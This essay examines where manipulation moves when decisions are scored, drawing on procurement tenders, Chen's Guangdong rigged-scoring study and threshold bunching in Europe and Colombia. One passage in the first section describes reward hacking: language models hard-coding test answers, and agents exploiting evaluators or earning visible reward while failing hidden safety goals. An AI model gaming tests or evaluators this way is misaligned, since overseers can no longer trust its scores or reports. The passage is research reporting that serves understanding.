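# Where manipulation moves when an automated evaluator scores the options

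## How a scored decision is made and where it can be manipulated

Governments, lenders, universities and technology companies settle many contested choices by scoring. Someone writes down what counts and how much, each option gets points, and the option with the most points wins, or every case past a cut-off is approved. The evaluator is whatever turns the options into scores. It can be a formula, a panel bound by fixed rules or an AI model. Scoring appeals to people partly because nobody can bribe a formula. But even when nobody can bribe or flatter the evaluator, people can still manipulate much of the decision, because scoring is one step in a longer process, and those with a stake in the result run most of the other steps.

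Public procurement, in which governments buy from private firms, illustrates those steps well because the law makes buyers write many of them down. It accounts for around 15% of EU GDP, according to the European Commission's notice *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules* (September 2026). For complex works and services, buyers often use a scoring auction, which the economists Camboni and Valbonesi describe as a tender in which a linear function weights price and quality, and the bidder with the highest total wins. Price alone still decides most contracts, with more than 60% going to the cheapest offer, according to *Public procurement to focus on long-term value, instead of short-term price tag* (2026), a press release from the environmental coalition ECOS. ECOS expects the Commission's proposed regulation to make quality count by default. If it does, weights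 and quality points will decide many more contracts.

### Two bids and five stages

Suppose a town wants a new roof for its school, and two firms bid. Bid A is good but expensive, and scores 70 out of 100 for price and 95 for quality. Bid B is adequate and cheap, and scores 100 for price and 80 for quality. The town has announced that price makes up 30% of the total and quality 70%. A gets 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 95 = 87.5 points and B gets 86, so A wins. Each later row of the table changes one thing in this example.

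| What changes | Stage | Who controls it | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 87.5 | 86 | A |
| A new eligibility rule that only A meets | Framing | The buyer | 87.5 | Not scored | A |
| Price counts for 60% | Criteria | The buyer | 80 | 92 | B |
| A harsher formula for price points | Criteria | The buyer | 83.6 | 86 | B |
| A false certificate lifts B's quality to 83 | Inputs | Bidder B | 87.5 | 88.1 | B |

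The evaluator adds up correctly in every row.

The first stage is framing, when the town decides whether to buy a roof, which firms may bid, when, and by which procedure. Suppose it requires every bidder to have roofed three schools in the county, and only A has. This excludes B before scoring. A would already win at the starting weights, so there the rule only makes its win safe. But if price had a 60% weight, B would otherwise win by 12 points, and the rule would give the win to A. An eligibility rule is crude but reliable, because it works whatever the scores turn out to be.

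Next the town sets the criteria, meaning the rules, weights and requirements the evaluator will use to score the bids. A and B tie when price counts for one-third of the score, and B wins when it counts for more. An official who wanted B could set the price weight at 40%, which would give B 88 points to A's 85 and be less conspicuous than 60%, since plenty of honest buyers would pick 40%. Someone also has to choose how to convert prices into points. Say A asks €1 million and B €700,000. If price points are the lowest price as a percentage of the bidder's own price, A gets 70. If a bidder instead loses one point for each percent by which its price exceeds the lowest, A gets about 57, and B wins without any change to the weights. Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij (2017), in *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender*, compared 38 formulas and concluded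 that the choice critically affects which bid wins.

The law only loosely constrains this stage. Under the *Rules on Public Contracts* in the EU's 2014 procurement directive, a buyer must state the relative weight of each criterion in the tender documents, and the criteria must not let it choose whomever it likes. This stops the town from picking the weights after opening the bids. It does much less to stop an official who already has a fair idea of what A and B will offer from setting weights that favor one of them. In *Rigging the Scores*, Chen finds procurement officers in China working with firms to set scoring rules that ensure a chosen winner.

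People still choose the criteria when software does the scoring. The Open Contracting Partnership's *AI in public procurement* (2026) reports that AI models for evaluating suppliers in South Africa include socioeconomic criteria alongside technical ones. Including them may well be good policy, but it is a choice someone made before any supplier was scored.

The bidders control most of the inputs, meaning the data and documents that the evaluator reads. B's real quality score is 80, and it needs more than about 82.1 to win. In a contest this close, the false certificate only has to add a little over two points. The same EU rules require buyers to verify bidders' information "in case of doubt", but a modest, plausible certificate may not raise any doubt.

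The evaluator then scores the options, and somebody acts on the score by signing the contract, supervising the work and agreeing to changes. B could win honestly on its low price and then negotiate the price back up once the old roof is off.

The OECD's *Preventing Corruption in Public Procurement* lists the corruption risks at ten steps of a purchase. Bid evaluation, the step where an incorruptible evaluator would help, is one of the ten. The risks listed there are conflicts of interest: officials' familiarity with bidders over time, gifts or the promise of a later job, and the lack of an effective second reviewer. Scoring bids by formula removes most of these risks. Six of the other steps come before evaluation, where the risks include specifications tailored to one company and contracts split to escape competition, and three come after it.

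*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) makes the same point about automated decisions in general. It argues that automation "relocates discretion" upstream, to the moment when someone designs or buys the system. Its example is Amazon's tool for screening job applicants' CVs. Amazon built the tool partly to avoid biased human judgement, but trained it on the company's own past hiring data, which carried the bias. Many individual biased decisions became a single design decision. Nobody at Amazon needed to intend that result, so the case shows relocated discretion more than manipulation, but someone who did want a slanted outcome would have the same opportunity to produce it at the design stage.

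### Goodhart's law, gaming and improvement

The pressure on the inputs is known as Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart described how monetary measures broke down once central banks adopted them as targets, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces this history through to machine learning. The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audits of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

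In the roofing example, a trade certificate is a fair sign of good work as long as mostly good firms bother to get one. Once it earns points that can win a contract, bad firms want it too, and some will find a way to get it without improving, which makes it a weaker sign of good work.

How much damage this does depends on how wrong the score can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure ever higher is useless for the real goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which version applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, or how often very large errors occur. If a false certificate can add at most three points, a bid with a very high total must still be fairly good, but if some trick can add sixty, the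 highest totals will tend to belong to bidders who found the trick. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the error are independent, and finds that this does not change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed.

Strathern's sentence does not always hold, because some people raise their score by getting better. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) distinguishes manipulation from improvement by giving each person features that the evaluator can observe and a true qualification that it cannot. Manipulation changes only the features, like cheating in an exam, while improvement changes both, like studying for it. Firm B could reach a quality score of 83 by submitting a forged certificate or by hiring a better site engineer, and its total would be 88.1 either way.

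Cofone and Strandburg argue that publishing a rule invites gaming only when four conditions all hold. The rule must rely on an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about. The person scored must be able to change that stand-in, must gain enough from the change to justify making it, and must be no more deserving afterward. The forged certificate meets all four conditions, but the engineer's case doesn't meet the last. Cofone and Strandburg also don't count it as gaming when someone uses knowledge of the rule to escape an unjustified refusal, which matters wherever the rule makes mistakes.

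Whoever sets the weights has some influence over which of these responses people choose. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model a student with a fixed amount of effort and a teacher who sees only a test score and a homework score. Studying raises both scores, while cheating on the test raises only the test score and looking up homework answers raises only the homework score.

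For example, suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each score, while an hour on either shortcut adds 3 points to the score it targets and nothing to the other. If the test is the whole grade, cheating earns 3 points an hour and study earns 2, so the student cheats. If the test and homework each count for half, study still earns 2 points an hour, but each shortcut earns only 1.5. Study earns more than either shortcut when the test's weight is between one-third and two-thirds.

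Now suppose the material is harder, and an hour of study adds only 1 point to each score. A student who splits the hour between the two shortcuts gains 1.5 points on each, so no choice of weights will make studying the better option. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this result. If people can improve the visible features by replacing the effort the evaluator wants with other effort, no scoring rule will induce the wanted effort. Otherwise, a simple weighted sum is enough to induce it. Well-chosen weights can therefore discourage gaming, but only where honest work is reasonably productive.

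### Who does the manipulating

Most research on gaming is about the person or firm being scored, such as a student or a bidder. They can manipulate only part of the process. A bidder can forge a certificate but cannot set the weight given to price, and Cofone and Strandburg note that a system's designer entirely controls its objectives and training data.

The official who sets up the decision has that reach. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023) object that the usual model has only two players, a test-taker who may cheat and an institution that only wants to measure accurately. They add society as a third player and treat the institution as self-interested too. One of their examples is a competent law graduate from a modest background who takes golf lessons because elite firms hire for "fit". In the two-player model, she is gaming the firm. In the three-player model,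 she has the legal skill that society wants firms to select for, and the suspect party is the firm, which was using golf as a stand-in for class. The county-roofs rule is similar. It tests roofing skill poorly but picks out firm A perfectly, so if the official wanted firm A to win, the rule contains no error for an auditor to find.

An AI system trained against the score can produce the same pattern without anyone wanting it. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so if the evaluator overrates some kind of output, training makes that kind more likely too. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines it as behaviour that maximises the stand-in reward while degrading or bypassing the intended goal, and traces it to Goodhart's law. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives examples such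 as an agent in a racing game that spins in circles collecting points and never finishes the race, and language models that hard-code the answers a software test expects when the task was to write code that works in general.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes two ways besides training that a system can come to exploit its evaluator: generating many outputs and keeping the one with the highest score, and revising the system's standing instructions. Suppose firm B has a language model draft a thousand versions of its bid, runs each through a copy of the town's scoring system and submits the one that scores highest. If the scoring system overrates some phrase, the winning draft will probably contain it, even if nobody at B has noticed the flaw. Some models also pursue the visible score without any training on the task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model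 Agents* (2026), frontier models placed in small grid-shaped test worlds earned high visible reward while doing poorly on safety objectives hidden from them, and further reinforcement learning did not correct this. In all these cases, the manipulation enters through the evaluator's inputs, because the evaluator reads what the system produces.

### Did it move, and what stopped it?

The OECD guide warns that integrity measures aimed at a single step may increase the risks at others. Displacement occurs when manipulation moves from a protected stage to another. The guide gives this risk as a reason to protect the whole process but provides no figures, so evidence is needed on how often displacement happens. It presumably depends on how hard the next-best route is to use. For any scored decision that someone has tried to protect, it is also necessary to find out whether the manipulation moved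 and, if it did not, what stopped it.

Neither is easy to establish. Suppose the town starts telephoning the trade body about every certificate, and false ones disappear. B may have given up or hired the engineer. Or B's owner may have persuaded the official who writes the tender documents to make price count for 40%. B then wins by 88 to 85 with every certificate genuine, and an auditor who counts only forged certificates will report that the checks worked. To tell these outcomes apart, the auditor needs records of the unprotected stages from both before and after the checks began.

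## Tailored scoring rules in Chinese public tenders

China's rules for large public tenders make it hard to bribe the people who score the bids, but officials and firms can still agree on a winner beforehand and write the scoring rules to favor that winner. *Rigging the Scores*, by the World Bank economist Qianmiao Chen, tries to measure how often this happens. It covers more than 300,000 purchases made between 2006 and January 2021 in one province, which is Guangdong according to Chen's *Reproducibility package for Rigging The Scores* (2025). Chen estimates that about 65% of scoring auctions had rigged rules, both in the November 2024 draft that set out the method and in the latest version, which the World Bank published in December 2025.

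### The safeguards

A Guangdong government department has to hold an open scoring auction when it wants to spend more than a set amount, which from 2020 was 4 million yuan for goods and services. The department publishes its budget, requirements and scoring criteria, and any firm then has a month to bid. The auction is valid only if at least three qualified firms take part. At least five randomly drawn experts score the bids by the published criteria.

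These safeguards make it hard for a firm to bribe the evaluators, who are drawn at random, and stop a buyer from rewriting the criteria after seeing the bids. The law also requires price to carry between 30% and 60% of the weight for goods, and between 10% and 30% for construction and services. Price points follow a fixed formula, the lowest price divided by the bidder's own, but the buyer has a lot of say over what earns quality points. An official who wants to control the result will therefore want price to count for little, and Chen finds that many buyers set its weight at the legal minimum. Some may do so because they care about quality, but Chen regards a weight above the minimum as a robust sign that a tender is clean.

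The department still sets the criteria. The finance and audit bureaus usually approve its purchasing plan, but auditors mostly check budgets, procedures and delivery, and they seldom know an industry well enough to recognise a pointless requirement. They also check open auctions less often than other purchases, which makes an open auction a good way to hide manipulation. One procurement official told Chen about a city leader and a firm's owner who agreed on a construction contract over a private dinner. Lower-level officials then held an open auction in which only that firm could meet all the requirements, and other firms submitted "zombie bids" to make the auction look competitive.

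### A rigged fertilizer tender

In a 2025 talk, Chen went through the documents for a county agriculture department's 2013 organic fertilizer tender, which had a budget of about 5 million yuan. Bidders needed registered capital of more than 5 million yuan, which was unusually large for a fertilizer firm at the time, and their product had to contain particular bacteria. The scoring rules rewarded recent contracts above a minimum size. They also called for an after-sales plan with responses within 30 minutes, so the firm had to be nearby.

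Exactly three firms bid.

| Firm | Quality (out of 70) | Price (out of 30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68.4 | 29.9 | 98.3 |
| B | 21.2 | 30.0 | 51.2 |
| C | 17.2 | 29.5 | 46.7 |

The price scores imply that B asked about 0.3% less than A, and C about 1.4% more. Quality decided the outcome. B already had all 30 price points, and A's quality score alone was higher than B's total, so B would have lost however little it charged for the fertilizer. An honest firm could see from the documents that it had little chance, so it had no reason to spend money on a bid.

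The department had set the price weight at 30%, the legal minimum for goods. At the legal maximum of 60%, with the same relative quality scores, B could have won by bidding about 45% less than A. That discount is still very steep, but the example shows why the price weight matters to someone rigging a tender.

The case is unusually well documented because it ended in a conviction. The department's deputy director confessed to manipulating the scoring rules, and firm A admitted promising a 5% kickback. A had also recruited B and C to reach the minimum of three bidders, and had prepared their bids for them. A court sentenced the official to seven years in prison. Investigators only found the case about five years after the tender, during another corruption inquiry. Nothing in Chen's account suggests that the experts on the committee did anything wrong, and A did meet the published criteria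 best.

### Testing for rigged rules

Chen points to two patterns we would expect if deals like this were common. First, about 61% of the province's auctions had exactly three bidders, the fewest the law allows, and only 4% had more than seven, compared with more than a fifth in comparable US data. Second, close results were rare in auctions with three bidders, where the losers tended to finish far behind the winner, as B and C did. This second pattern disappears from the overall distribution for auctions with four or more bidders, although some of those also had very large gaps.

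A large winning margin is strange because points cost money. A firm that expects to win by 20 points could offer lower quality, or ask a higher price if the budget allows, and still win. Chen's test uses this reasoning to predict how strong the losing bidders should be.

It starts by estimating, for every bid, the best score the firm could have offered without making a loss. Chen calls this the firm's pseudotype, but "break-even score" is easier to remember. A firm normally bids below its break-even score in order to make a profit, and how far below depends on the competition. If s is the score it actually offered, the break-even score k is

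k = s + G(s) / ((n − 1) × g(s))

where n is the number of bidders, G(s) is the share of bids in similar auctions that score below s, and g(s) is how densely bids are packed around s. Suppose three firms bid, and one scores 80. Half of all bids in similar auctions score lower, and about 2.5% fall within any one-point range near 80. The firm held back 0.5 / (2 × 0.025) = 10 points, so its break-even score is 90. With more bidders, or with more bids packed around 80, it would have held back less, because each point would have mattered more to its chance of winning.

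In an honest auction, the theory predicts that the winner's score equals the break-even score it expects its strongest rival to have, because a lower score would risk losing and a higher one would give up profit. A very high winning score therefore implies strong rivals. In the fertilizer tender, firm A scored 98.3. Chen estimates that in similar competitive auctions, a firm with that score would face rivals with an average break-even score of 90.7, but B and C averaged 53.9. The test rejects the hypothesis that the auction was competitive, with a p-value of 0.002.

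Rigged auctions distort the estimates of what normal bidding looks like. Chen therefore removes the auctions that fail the test, estimates again from the rest, and repeats this until few enough of the remaining auctions fail. Chen then uses the final estimates to test every auction again.

In that last round, 65% of auctions failed. The share was 70% with three bidders and 48% with five. Chen used a 10% significance level, at which about one honest auction in ten fails by chance. If the test caught every rigged auction, a 65% failure rate would mean that about 61% were rigged. A separate method, which compares winners with their strongest rivals across whole groups of auctions, also gives 61%. Correcting for the very large number of tests lowers the share to 57%, and the same correction at a 5% significance level lowers it to 45%. The headline figure is therefore at the top of the range Chen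 reports.

The test detects weak losers, so it can miss rigged auctions with close results. Chen (2024), in *Essays on Public Procurement and Firms in China*, used another method for those. When two firms finish almost level, luck largely decides who wins, so narrow winners and narrow losers should have asked similar prices on average. In auctions that led to formal complaints, the winners had asked about 5% more than the losers who complained. Chen infers that at least 20% of those auctions and 13% of close auctions in the full data were corrupt.

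### Innocent explanations

The test detects weak rivals, which can have other causes. The firms might have agreed among themselves who would win, without an official's help. One would then expect the same firms to meet repeatedly, but Chen finds that 86% of the pairs of firms that ever bid against each other did so no more than twice, as did 96% of groups of three. This makes long-running cartels an unlikely explanation for most of the gaps, but it doesn't rule out a firm asking two friendly companies to bid just once so that there are enough bidders.

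Or the winner might simply be much better than its rivals. Chen replies that Chinese markets are fragmented, with a concentration index that averages 335 across industries, while a market usually counts as concentrated at 2,500. I don't find this very reassuring, because a particular county may have only one decent supplier of something specialised.

The evaluators could also be at fault. In *An Empirical Study of Scoring Auctions and Quality Manipulation Corruption*, Huang (2019) used Chinese tenders for server rooms to test whether evaluators exaggerate a favoured firm's quality score in return for a bribe. Such exaggeration would produce a large gap even under fair criteria.

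To find out whether the criteria were to blame, Chen hired five experts from the province's own pool of evaluators to read the documents for 500 randomly chosen tenders. The experts didn't know who had bid or won. Their main task was to highlight any requirement the project didn't need, and Chen counted a tender as rigged if even one requirement was highlighted.

| | Expert highlighted a rule | Expert highlighted nothing | Total |
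|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the test | 317 | 32 | 349 |
| Passed the test | 58 | 93 | 151 |
| Total | 375 | 125 | 500 |

Experts had highlighted something in 91% of the tenders that failed the test (317 of 349), the figure both versions of the study give in their abstracts. That figure is less impressive given that the experts highlighted something in 75% of all the tenders, though the share was only 38% among those that passed. The test and the experts agreed on 82% of tenders, whereas two unrelated sets of labels with the same totals would have agreed on about 60%. The test therefore does detect something real about the documents, but less than the 91% suggests.

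One expert read a county's 2021 tender for closed-circuit television equipment, which asked for an advanced information security certificate that the job didn't seem to need. Buyers usually ask for three basic system certificates together, but this tender asked for only two, and the expert suspected that the intended winner lacked the third. Only one manufacturer could supply the test reports that the tender called for. Chen recalls that the expert named the likely supplier and that this firm had won the contract. It scored 97 points to the runner-up's 67, although its price was about 11% higher.

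The experts saw only the documents, so an outstanding bidder, a private cartel or a bribed evaluator could not have influenced what they highlighted. Since they highlighted rules far more often in tenders with large gaps, the rules probably explain many of the gaps. Intent is harder to establish, because a cautious official might copy a long list of certificates from an old tender and shut out most firms without taking a bribe. The questionnaire also asked separately about brands, certificates, staff, past experience and several other things, so the experts had many chances to find something unnecessary.

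The winners of auctions that failed the test were more often local and connected to the state, and they were less productive than the winners of other auctions. If large gaps mostly reflected outstanding firms, we would expect these winners to be more productive, so favouritism is the most likely explanation overall. Still, I read the 65% as an estimate of how many tenders lacked real competition, mostly because of restrictive rules, rather than as a count of bribes.

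### How tailored criteria help a cartel

Chen treats collusion between firms mainly as a rival explanation, but firms can collude with each other and with an official at the same time. Lambert Mogiliansky and Kosenok (2008) model this combination in *Fine-tailored for the Cartel*. Two firms compete for a series of public contracts. Each project has several quality features, and each firm is good at producing at least one of them. Only an official knows how much the public values each feature, and the official announces the scoring rule.

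An example shows what the official can do for a firm. Suppose a project has two features, durability and insulation, and the public values each unit of either at 0.5. Firm 1 can provide q units of durability at a cost of q²/2 and q units of insulation at a cost of q². Firm 2 has agreed not to compete, so firm 1 can charge as much as its quality points justify. Under an honest rule, firm 1 does best by providing 0.5 units of durability and 0.25 of insulation. It charges 0.375, spends 0.1875 and keeps 0.1875 as profit.

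If the official instead puts all the weight on durability, Firm 1 provides one unit of durability and no insulation. It charges 1, spends 0.5 and keeps 0.5, more than double its earlier profit. The public pays 1 for a project it values at 0.5.

This arrangement tends to fail when there is only one contract. Each firm would like the other to pay for the favourable rule, and would then undercut it in the auction. In the model, only the winner pays, and only if it asked for that rule, so the official may receive nothing. An official who expects this refuses to grant favours, and in the equilibrium that Lambert Mogiliansky and Kosenok describe, no firm asks for one.

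With a long series of contracts, the firms can take turns winning. Cartels usually struggle to decide who should win each contract, because costs and public needs keep changing and members have reasons to lie about their costs. If the official tailors the criteria to whichever firm's turn it is, the members no longer need to know each other's costs or what the public needs. A fixed order also makes cheating obvious at once.

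The model gives reason to doubt that rotating officials between posts, a common remedy, would prevent collusion. In the model, a different official handles each contract, and the cartel still works. Lambert Mogiliansky and Kosenok conclude that rotation would make collusion more profitable. They see more promise in punishments that increase with the size of the distortion, because the cartel can then only partly tailor the criteria to suit itself.

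I doubt many Guangdong tenders involve firms taking turns like this, because the same firms rarely meet. The fertilizer tender avoided the free-riding problem more crudely. Its requirements were so restrictive that a rival could hardly have undercut A, and A wrote the other two bids itself.

Scoring doesn't always help cartels. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions*, found that winning bids fell significantly after Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation introduced subjective quality scores, in a way that ordinary competition doesn't explain. They interpret this as evidence that unpredictable scores made it harder for cartel members to monitor each other. The effect of scoring probably depends on whether the official is part of the scheme. An independent official's discretion over the scores can disrupt a cartel,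 but a corrupt official can use discretion over the criteria to keep it together.

### Investigations and a simulated remedy

China began a large anti-corruption campaign in 2012, and Chen studied how a department's tenders changed after one of its officials came under investigation. In the next quarter, the department was 5 percentage points more likely to choose an open auction, but the effect soon faded. Its auctions attracted up to 0.3 more bidders on average. The share that failed the test fell by about 6 percentage points, but the drop was clear only in the third quarter, probably because departments plan their purchases months ahead. The improvement came from investigations of senior officials, while investigations of junior officials did not change the share that failed.

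Chen found no lasting reduction. In the 2025 talk, Chen suggested that firms form new connections with the people who replace the officials under investigation. If so, investigations interrupt particular relationships but leave firms the opportunity to have criteria tailored to them, since the new officials also write the criteria.

Chen proposes that anonymous experts review the tender documents before the auction, and that the department be made to revise any rules the experts find unnecessary. The evidence comes from a model rather than a trial. Chen took the 500 tenders the experts had read, removed the rules they had highlighted, and simulated how the firms would have bid.

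| Simulated change | Price | Quality | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary rules removed | −12.2% | +4.3% | +6.8% |
| Rules removed and two more bidders | −14.5% | +3.9% | +9.6% |

About 70% of the overall gain comes from making the chosen winner compete, and about 30% from the extra bidders. The draft's totals are inconsistent. The table above uses its detailed results, but the introduction gives an 18% fall in price, a 3% rise in quality and an 11% rise in overall welfare, with the same 70–30 split. The December 2025 version puts the welfare gain at 10%, which is closer to the detailed results. A World Bank reviewer who re-ran Chen's code in April 2025 reproduced the detailed results but did not check the data against public records. A price reduction of about 15% is therefore better supported than 18%.

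Even 15% depends on strong assumptions. Chen can't infer a rigged winner's costs from its bids, so he predicts them from the costs of similar firms in competitive auctions. The number of extra bidders is also a rough guess. After investigations, Chen found 0.17 more bidders per auction and a 5.8-percentage-point fall in the chance of failing the test, which implies 2.9 more bidders for each auction that becomes clean. The simulation uses two. But investigations might attract bidders for other reasons, such as firms hearing that a rival has lost its contact in the department.

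More importantly, the simulation doesn't let officials respond. An official who can't ask for a pointless certificate might write vaguer criteria. In nine of the 500 tenders, the experts highlighted no unnecessary rule but said that the scoring was too subjective. Vague criteria give evaluators more freedom, so a firm would have more to gain from bribing them, and preventing bribery would depend more on the random draw. Officials could also avoid the review by splitting a contract so that each part falls below the threshold for an open auction. And the reviewers would need a reason to be honest, as Chen acknowledges.

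Raising the weight on price looks less promising because the rule applies to every buyer, including those with good reasons to care about quality. Chen simulated a 10-point increase and found that winners of rigged auctions would cut their prices by about 8%, with little change in quality. But in honest auctions, prices would fall by only 3% and quality by 6.5%. The overall effect across all auctions is too small to distinguish from zero. A 20-point increase would lower welfare by about 4%.

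Since 2025, China has run national campaigns to review old tenders for bid rigging, according to Li and Caldwell's *Enhanced enforcement against bid rigging in China* (2026). Trivium China's *Legislature seeks input on Government Procurement Law* (2026) describes a draft revision of the law that would require bidding qualifications to relate to expected performance. This could rule out something like the capital requirement in the fertilizer tender, but it would help less if officials moved the same preferences into the scoring criteria.

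The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that the government also wants AI tools to flag irregularities in tender documents and supervise review committees. *China Issues New Guidelines to Accelerate AI Adoption in Bidding and Tendering* (Werner, 2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for core uses such as inspecting tender documents. An AI inspector would do roughly the job that Chen gave the five experts, and would examine the criteria before anyone bids. An AI that only evaluates bids, like the one Albania plans to use, would also have given firm A the contract.

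## Contracts split or reclassified to avoid competitive tendering

An official who wants a particular firm to win does not need to rig the scoring criteria if the purchase never goes to an open tender. Tendering every small purchase would cost more than it saved, so most governments require a tender only above a set contract value, called a threshold. Below it, officials can use a simpler procedure and often choose which firms to approach. The procedure therefore depends on a cost estimate that the buyer usually makes.

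Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, describe how this works in Colombia, where in 2019 the smallest agencies could use the simplest procedure for purchases of up to $7,112. To stay under this limit, an agency that needs something worth $7,250 can estimate the value at $6,900 or split the purchase into two contracts of $4,000 each. Splitting is illegal in Colombia, but lowering the estimate isn't. The final bill may also exceed the estimate, as it did in 13% of contracts under the simplest procedure.

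Officials can also relabel a purchase without changing its value. Procurement laws usually exempt emergency purchases and products that only one firm sells, so an official can claim that one of these exemptions applies. IACRC's *Red Flag*, part of a guide for corruption investigators, adds that officials can raise the tendering threshold, for example from $50,000 to $100,000.

### How researchers measure bunching

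Undervaluing and splitting both tend to cause bunching, an unnatural pile-up of contracts just below the threshold. Without manipulation, the number of contracts should fall fairly smoothly as their value rises. A researcher sorts the contracts into narrow bands of value and fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands just below the threshold. The researcher then compares the real counts in those bands with the curve. Here is an invented example with bands 250,000 crowns wide:

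| Crowns below the threshold | Curve predicts | Observed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000–750,000 | 22 | 25 | 3 |
| 250,000–500,000 | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| 0–250,000 | 18 | 120 | 102 |
| Total | 60 | 180 | 120 |

The curve predicts an average of 20 contracts per band, so the excess of 120 is six times what a band would normally hold. The method can't be used to identify which 120 of the 180 contracts officials manipulated.

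Thresholds also tend to be round numbers, and honest people often round their estimates. A town might write down 20 million for a road that could cost 19 or 21. Counts from before the threshold existed help correct for this. If the same three bands held 100 contracts then, the threshold probably accounts for about 80 of the 180 rather than 120.

### Hidden owners in the Czech Republic

In July 2006, a Czech reform let public bodies invite at least five firms of their choice to bid on smaller contracts. Before then, they had to let any firm bid. The threshold for construction contracts was 20 million crowns, or about $1 million. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) studies how public bodies responded. An earlier draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), gives detailed figures for more than 45,000 contracts.

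After the reform, there were 581 more construction contracts just below the threshold than the curve predicted, more than nine times the normal number in a band. The excess was about three times the normal number for services and twice for goods. Together, the extra contracts equalled about 11% of all contracts that public bodies awarded through the new procedure.

Comparing the same bands before and after the reform gives smaller but still large effects. The number of contracts in the last band below the threshold rose by 156% for construction, 182% for services and 113% for goods. Construction prices rose between 2007 and 2010, but the pile-up stayed at 20 million crowns. If public bodies had simply needed many projects of about that size, the pile-up would have risen with prices.

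Palguta and Pertold then looked at who won. Czech companies could at that time issue bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds them and leave no record of ownership, so an official could secretly own part of a bidder. After the reform, the chance that a construction contract just below the threshold went to a firm with hidden owners roughly tripled, rising by about 3 percentage points. It rose by just over 1 point for services and did not clearly change for goods.

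Relative to the estimated value, public bodies also paid firms with hidden owners 8.9 percentage points more for construction than they paid other winners just below the threshold, and 6.3 points more for services. An official who only wants to save time has no obvious reason to prefer such a firm or pay it more. Palguta (2014), in *Concealed Ownership of Contractors, Manipulation of Tenders*, also found that bunching increased much more among contracts won by these firms.

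Although the share of construction contracts just below the threshold that went to firms with hidden owners tripled, it was still only about 4%. This is good evidence of favouritism in some contracts, but little evidence of why officials kept the others below the threshold. The Czech Republic banned anonymous bearer shares from 2014, but Palguta and Pertold note that offshore companies can also hide conflicts of interest.

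The thresholds changed again in 2012 and 2016. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) found bunching at the thresholds before and after both changes. Prices fell when officials had less discretion, but not on contracts with politically connected firms.

### What Hungarian buyers did with more discretion

A rule Hungary adopted in 2011 let buyers invite at least three firms of their choice, instead of holding an open auction, if they expected the goods or services to cost less than 25 million forints (about $90,000). *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs 2024) used the reform to study the effects of discretion. The 2017 working paper, *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, covers about 51,000 contracts from 2009 to 2014. Buyers used invitations for about 3.5% of contracts before the reform and for more than half afterwards.

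There was a spike in contracts just below 25 million forints and a shortage just above. The Hungarian news site Atlatszo found bids as high as 24,999,999 forints. The spike remained when Szucs added together all of a buyer's contracts with the same firm in a year, so splitting doesn't seem to have been the main method. This check would miss a project that a buyer divided among several firms, but it suggests that many buyers shrank their projects or their estimates.

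Around the threshold, prices were about 9% higher and winning firms about 32% less productive when buyers used invitations instead of open auctions. But the buyers who chose invitations may have been different to begin with. A corrupt or incompetent buyer might be especially keen to avoid an open auction, and might pick a weak firm even if it held one.

Szucs used the period before the reform to separate the two effects. A buyer could fit a 26-million-forint project under the threshold by shrinking it slightly, but would have to cut a 60-million-forint project by more than half. The reform should therefore have greatly changed the mix of buyers still holding open auctions for small contracts, but barely changed it for large ones. Szucs compared how the results of open auctions changed at different contract sizes to estimate how much the choice of procedure depended on the type of buyer.

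After this correction, discretion raised prices by about 8% and lowered the winners' productivity by about 12%, although the productivity estimate is imprecise. Much of the original productivity gap therefore came from differences between buyers who wanted discretion and those who didn't. This counts against the idea that the officials avoiding auctions were mostly competent ones who wanted to use their better judgement.

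The number of bidders barely changed at the threshold, so the higher prices probably had more to do with which firms competed than with how many. Among tenders near the threshold that attracted at least one firm with ties to the governing party, a connected firm was 28 percentage points more likely to win if the buyer had used invitations. That figure is not adjusted for differences between buyers.

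The spike was also larger when a connected firm took part. Connected firms might have been more interested in contracts without an open auction, so Szucs compared types of product instead and found a larger spike where connected firms were common. In Szucs's model, buyers were willing to give up an extra 25 percentage points of contract value to gain discretion when a connected firm was bidding.

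In the model, the best threshold is around 6 million forints, about a quarter of the actual one. With a low threshold, the least efficient buyers waste less public money because they shrink their projects to get below it.

### Staying below a threshold to save paperwork

Strong bunching at thresholds can occur even when officials can't choose the winner. In Colombia, the thresholds only determine which kind of auction an agency must hold, and officials can't decide whom to invite to any of them. Ivars and Olave Cruz still found strong bunching among about 120,000 contracts from national agencies.

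Agencies probably keep contracts below the lower threshold to save time, since the simplest auction takes about two weeks and the next simplest about four. Bunching below that threshold was almost twice as common in the last quarter of the year, when agencies had more need to hurry to spend their budgets, as in the second or third. Ivars and Olave Cruz found no effect at that threshold on the number of bids, how often the same firms won, or the gap between estimated and final cost.

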